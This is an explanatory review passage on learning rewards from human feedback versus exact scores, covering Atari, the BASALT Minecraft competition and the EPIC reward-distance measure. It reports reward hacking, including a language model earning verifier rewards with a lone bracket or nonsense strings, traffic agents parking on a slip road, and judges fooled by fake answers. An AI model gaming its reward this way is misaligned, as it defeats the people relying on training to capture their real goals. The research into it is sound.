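The researchers then trained the small model specifically to verify answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of examples. But after about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning, the larger model began earning rewards by answering with a single bracket or a long string of nonsense. Its best average score was 55.6, and its performance later collapsed. The verifier's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict this failure, just as test accuracy did not predict the failure of Tien and colleagues' robot rewards.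 A different verifier, which gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, showed no sign of being hacked during training.

Agents did not hack the rules in these experiments. But an exact rule can still be hacked if it rewards the wrong behaviour, as Q\*bert's own score does through a loophole. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the reward to be reliable enough that optimising it improves the real task, which is a more useful standard than perfection.

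### Has progress been faster where answers can be checked?

Many researchers think so. Cai and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in reasoning to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes reinforcement learning for reasoning as strongest when the reward can be checked. These are expert judgements, and no known study measures progress on tasks with and without checkable answers on a common scale. Progress is also easier to demonstrate when answers can be checked, and Cai and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to other tasks. The best controlled evidence is their experiment, in which the checker outperformed the learned reward in all four comparisons.

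The reward only partly explains the success in mathematics. The largest model solved 44% of the DeepMath problems before its reinforcement learning began, whereas an Atari agent usually starts with random play. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence that training with checkable rewards may mostly bring out abilities a model already has, instead of adding much new knowledge. If so, much of the model's success comes from pretraining, and a comparison with Atari exaggerates the effect of the checkable reward.

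The boundary between the two kinds of task is also shifting. Cai and colleagues describe work in which a language model grades open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a strong model has written in advance. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* trains a language model to reason about an answer before scoring it, and uses the scores as the reward. Such judges make reinforcement learning possible where no rule can decide what is correct, but they can be fooled. Huang and colleagues tested language models as judges on 13 kinds of fake answer. A general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the fake answers on average, while a version of the same size specialised for mathematics accepted 12%.

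## What does the gap imply for reward learning research?

Tucker and colleagues drew a practical conclusion from the gap they described in 2018. Their argument has three steps:

1. Good results need both a powerful optimiser (the algorithm that trains the agent) and an accurate reward. Reinforcement learning, they write, "is only as strong as its weakest link".
2. Optimisers for known objectives are much stronger than the tools for learning objectives.
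3. Closing this gap is therefore critical for AI that serves people's own goals.

Christiano and colleagues had stated a similar long-term aim a year earlier, which was to make learning a task from human preferences no harder than learning it from a programmed reward. As long as learning from preferences remains harder, the strongest agents will tend to pursue goals that happen to be easy to score.

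Atari scores don't measure how hard reward learning and optimisers are to improve, so the gap alone doesn't show that an extra year of work on reward learning is worth more than an extra year on optimisers.

### Does the weaker part set the limit?

Suppose the optimiser's quality is 0.9 and the reward's is 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the weaker part alone sets the limit, the result is 0.3, and even a perfect optimiser would not raise it. If the two qualities multiply, the result is 0.27. Improving the optimiser by 0.1 then adds 0.03, while improving the reward by 0.1 adds 0.09. In both cases, work on the weaker part raises the result more, provided equal improvements take the same effort.

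The weaker part varies by game. In five of the nine games that Ibarz and colleagues tested, an agent trained on the exact score still played worse than the human demonstrator, so the second step of the argument was doubtful for those games and that algorithm. That step is better supported now, because agents trained on the score can beat the human reference in all 57 games. However, HackAtari's modified games show that such skill can be narrow.

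### When a better optimiser makes the result worse

A stronger optimiser can make a wrong reward more harmful, because it pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately flawed rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agents' networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

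In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average commute, but the flawed reward favoured high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while large networks stopped their car on the slip road. Average speed rose because nobody on the motorway had to brake, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car never arrived. The flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases, so a high correlation would not have ruled out this kind of failure.

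The Riverraid results were mixed. One flawed reward encouraged the agent to stay alive and shoot as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so the flaw did no harm. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level. With another reward, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

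*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that such declines are likely across a wide range of environments and flawed rewards. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern when the reward comes from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checkers. Early in training, high reward correlates with real quality. Later, the model produces unfamiliar outputs whose reward depends mostly on superficial features.

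This evidence supports work on reward learning more strongly than the weakest-link argument does, because better optimisers can lower performance when the reward stays the same. But four of the nine flawed rewards caused no such drop. An inexact reward can be good enough if the agent has nothing to gain from the reward's errors.

### Is the comparison fair?

An agent trained on the score receives far more information than one trained on human judgements. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, it received nearly 400 times as much by a rough count. The gap may therefore reflect the amount of information available more than the quality of the learning methods.

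In practice, however, scarce information is part of the problem. Tucker and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning needs millions of frames, and that collecting as many frames of human demonstrations would be slow and prohibitively expensive. In their view, reward learning has to work with orders of magnitude less human data. Giving both agents equal information would show which method uses it better, but not how well an agent can learn from the feedback people can provide.

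Making feedback cheaper has limited value by itself. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari runs, human judgements cost about as much as computing, so they concluded that further savings on feedback had diminishing returns. Free judgements would have cut the total cost by more than half, but the agents would have played no better. More judgements did not reliably raise scores either, which suggests that research should focus on what the judgements cover and how accurate they are.

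Another objection is that better optimisers also improve reward learning, because most reward learning methods train an agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For example, Ibarz and colleagues greatly raised the score in Enduro by switching from A2C to Q-learning. Part of the gap can evidently close without new ideas about learning rewards.

The benefit does not carry over automatically, because most optimisers assume a fixed reward. A stronger optimiser also finds more of the errors in a learned reward, which helps only if people keep judging new clips and so correct those errors.

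### Recovering a score is not learning what people value

People's goals are often much harder to state than the true reward in Breakout, which is a short rule about bricks. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a woman who asks an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace without realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A good assistant would point this out before buying the necklace, but nobody could list in advance every situation in which an assistant should hesitate.

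Atari can still show that a method is inadequate. A method that can't recover "one point per brick" from good evidence is unlikely to recover a more complicated goal. Success in Atari is much weaker evidence that a method will recover such a goal, and some failures have little to do with the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may fail because it never reaches the first key.

Shah and colleagues also object that a game can reveal its own goal, citing the curiosity-driven agents that score well in Atari. They cite a similar result for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent that received a constant reward of log 2 ≈ 0.69 at every step reached about a third of the expert's score just by not falling over.

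### BASALT: tasks without a score

Shah and colleagues designed BASALT to avoid these problems. It takes place in Minecraft, where players build, explore and choose their own goals. The environment gives no reward, only a short description of each task in English:

- **FindCave.** Explore the surrounding area and find a cave.
- **MakeWaterfall.** Create a waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic photograph of it. Throwing a snowball counts as taking the photograph.
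- **CreateVillageAnimalPen.** Build a pen beside a village house and lure two animals into it.
- **BuildVillageHouse.** Build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better agent. TrueSkill, a rating system for players who compete in pairs, converted these choices into scores. Teams could use any method, including scripts and hand-written rewards, but could not extract extra data from the simulator. The organisers retrained the leading entries with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback.

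Ten teams entered all four tasks in the first competition, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The winning team, KAIROS, combined scripted steps with a navigation policy copied from demonstrations and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. Its average score of 0.67 came almost entirely from the waterfall task. The second team used IQ-Learn, which infers a reward from demonstrations, and averaged 0.61. The organisers' behavioural cloning baseline averaged −0.21. The difference between the top two teams is too small to reliably rank the mostly scripted approach above inferring a reward.

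The third team, NotYourRL, followed the method of Ibarz and colleagues. It ran out of time to collect human judgements, so it labelled clips automatically, ranking human play above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward network predicted more than 80% of these labels correctly in every task, but training the agent with it brought no visible improvement, so the team submitted its cloned agent. The labels probably contained too little information about the tasks, since a network can learn to recognise human play without learning what makes a good waterfall.

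The second competition gave teams a better start by letting them build on VPT, a pretrained model that could already move around and explore Minecraft, and on more than 600 hours of demonstrations. The table shows selected results from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Entry | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two human experts | | 2.43 |
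| GoUp (first place) | Scripts, object detectors and a fine-tuned VPT | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Improved behavioural cloning | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | IQ-Learn with human preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward from preferences | −0.38 |
| Random actions | | −1.35 |

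Both entries that learned a reward from preferences finished just below the cloning baseline. This is evidence against those two systems under a tight budget, but only weak evidence against the approach in general. KABasalt, for example, had to deal with incompatible interfaces between VPT and existing reinforcement learning software. The results are also from 2022, and pretrained models have improved greatly since then.

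Hand-written rules did better than the organisers expected. In the LessWrong discussion *BASALT: A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, one organiser predicted that such rules would not be enough unless a team spent a great deal of time on them. The winners of both competitions relied partly on scripts. These teams still fell far short of human players, so the tasks resisted hand-written solutions, but a team can rank high in BASALT without making progress in learning from people.

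Human judging also has drawbacks. The first competition needed thousands of comparisons, and about 80% of the answers were draws. The second used different judges, who had to explain their choices, and draws fell to between 27% and 44%, depending on the task. TrueSkill scores also depend on which agents took part, so scores from the two years are not comparable. Shah and colleagues also say that teams found it hard to tell whether a change had improved their agent, a problem that a hidden score solves immediately. *BEDD* has since turned the competition into a standing benchmark with a public dataset.

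### Measuring the reward directly

Atari scores and BASALT judgements evaluate the agent's play. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why good play can conceal a bad reward. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and appears to have learned the goal perfectly. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, which the person likes least. Bad play can also mislead, because the learned reward may be right and the optimiser at fault.

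Comparing two rewards number by number does not work either. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 per brick are almost identical as numbers, but one teaches an agent to break bricks and the other to avoid them. Conversely, rewards with very different numbers can lead to the same play. Doubling every reward changes nothing, and neither does *potential shaping*, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to s′, where Φ is any function of the situation. If Φ measures closeness to a key, the agent gains by approaching the key and loses the gain again by stepping back, so it can't profit from walking to and fro.

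Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward R to a standard form,

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average E is over randomly chosen situations S and S′ and a random action A. Any shaping adds an amount to the first term and, on average, subtracts the same amount from the rest, so it cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of play, and the distance is

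√((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The researchers tested EPIC on a task where a simulated point must move around a wall to reach a goal. For each reward, the table shows its distance from the true reward and the true returns of agents trained on it. Values nearer zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Agent trained alongside the reward | New agent | New agent, wall moved |
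|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from exact reward labels | 0.03 | | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.06 | | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, using situations only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, using situations and actions | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Tucker and colleagues adapted AIRL, an adversarial method, to video games. AIRL's own agents played about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but the rewards it learned were almost useless for training new agents. So even if their agent had matched its expert in Enduro, its score would not have shown that the method had learned the objective.

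The EPIC distance between two reward functions depends on the sample of play used to measure it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that was correct everywhere except at one distant spot, where it gave more reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 on random play, which rarely reached that spot, but new agents trained on it failed. The distance rose to 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert play.

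EPIC's theoretical guarantee is also loose. It limits how much true return an agent can lose by perfectly optimising the learned reward, but with γ = 0.99 the limit is at least 1,600 times the EPIC distance, in units of the true reward's typical size. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that EPIC gives no upper or lower bound on worst-case loss when that loss is defined over all pairs of policies, not only the best ones. The STARC measures give both bounds but, unlike EPIC, require knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

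*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that calculating EPIC exactly requires every possible transition between situations, which is feasible only in small environments. For an Atari game, EPIC would have to be approximated from samples. All these measures also need a true reward for comparison, so, as Michaud and colleagues point out, EPIC alone reveals little about accuracy in tasks where nobody can write the reward down. This is a reason to keep some test environments with a hidden score.

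### Training a new agent on the learned reward

A simpler test is to train a new agent on the frozen reward. Ibarz and colleagues' learned rewards failed this test in three Atari games, and McKinney and colleagues call for more such tests.

The test takes a lot of compute, and the optimiser could still be the cause of a failure. Researchers can check for this, as Tien and colleagues did with their robots. Training length also matters, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* recommends training the new agent for as many steps as the researchers used when they repaired the reward.

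Moving the wall in the maze made the test harder because the agent could no longer succeed by repeating its old route. Researchers could use HackAtari to run a similar experiment in Atari, learning a reward in the ordinary game and then training a new agent on it in a modified version. No such experiment is known.

### What Atari is still good for

Castro accepts that Atari may have outlived its usefulness if the only aim is to play the games well. He argues that benchmarks exist to advance science and that researchers should use them to learn how and why agents behave as they do. He wants benchmarks that are well understood, varied, easy to extend and free of the experimenter's bias. Atari does well on the last point because its games were not made for research. BASALT's organisers, by contrast, chose its tasks to require human feedback.

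Castro writes about reinforcement learning in general, but his argument also applies to reward learning. An Atari experiment can show which situations a learned reward gets wrong, because the true reward is available at every step. The experiment is also cheap to repeat, and researchers can compare the results with work going back to 2017. These are good reasons to use Atari for diagnosis, even if a high score is weak evidence about human values.

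### Where the field stands in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Atari for reward learning, but on a small scale. Zhao and colleagues tested six games in 2025, and Bajgar and colleagues tested two in 2026. Research on learning from preferences has largely moved to robots, driving and language models, but it still uses the method developed on Atari. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), for instance, treats the approach of Christiano and colleagues as the standard framework.

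Several recent projects combine known and learned rewards instead of choosing between them. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on

programmed reward + λ × learned human reward,

where λ sets the weight of the human part, and compares them with agents trained on the programmed reward alone. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* has a language model write many candidate reward functions and keeps those that agree best with stored preferences.

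*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its preferences from an AI model that compares single images. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so in principle a mistaken preference can slow the agent's learning but can't change its goal. That protection requires a correct task reward, which is missing in the tasks that reward learning was meant for.
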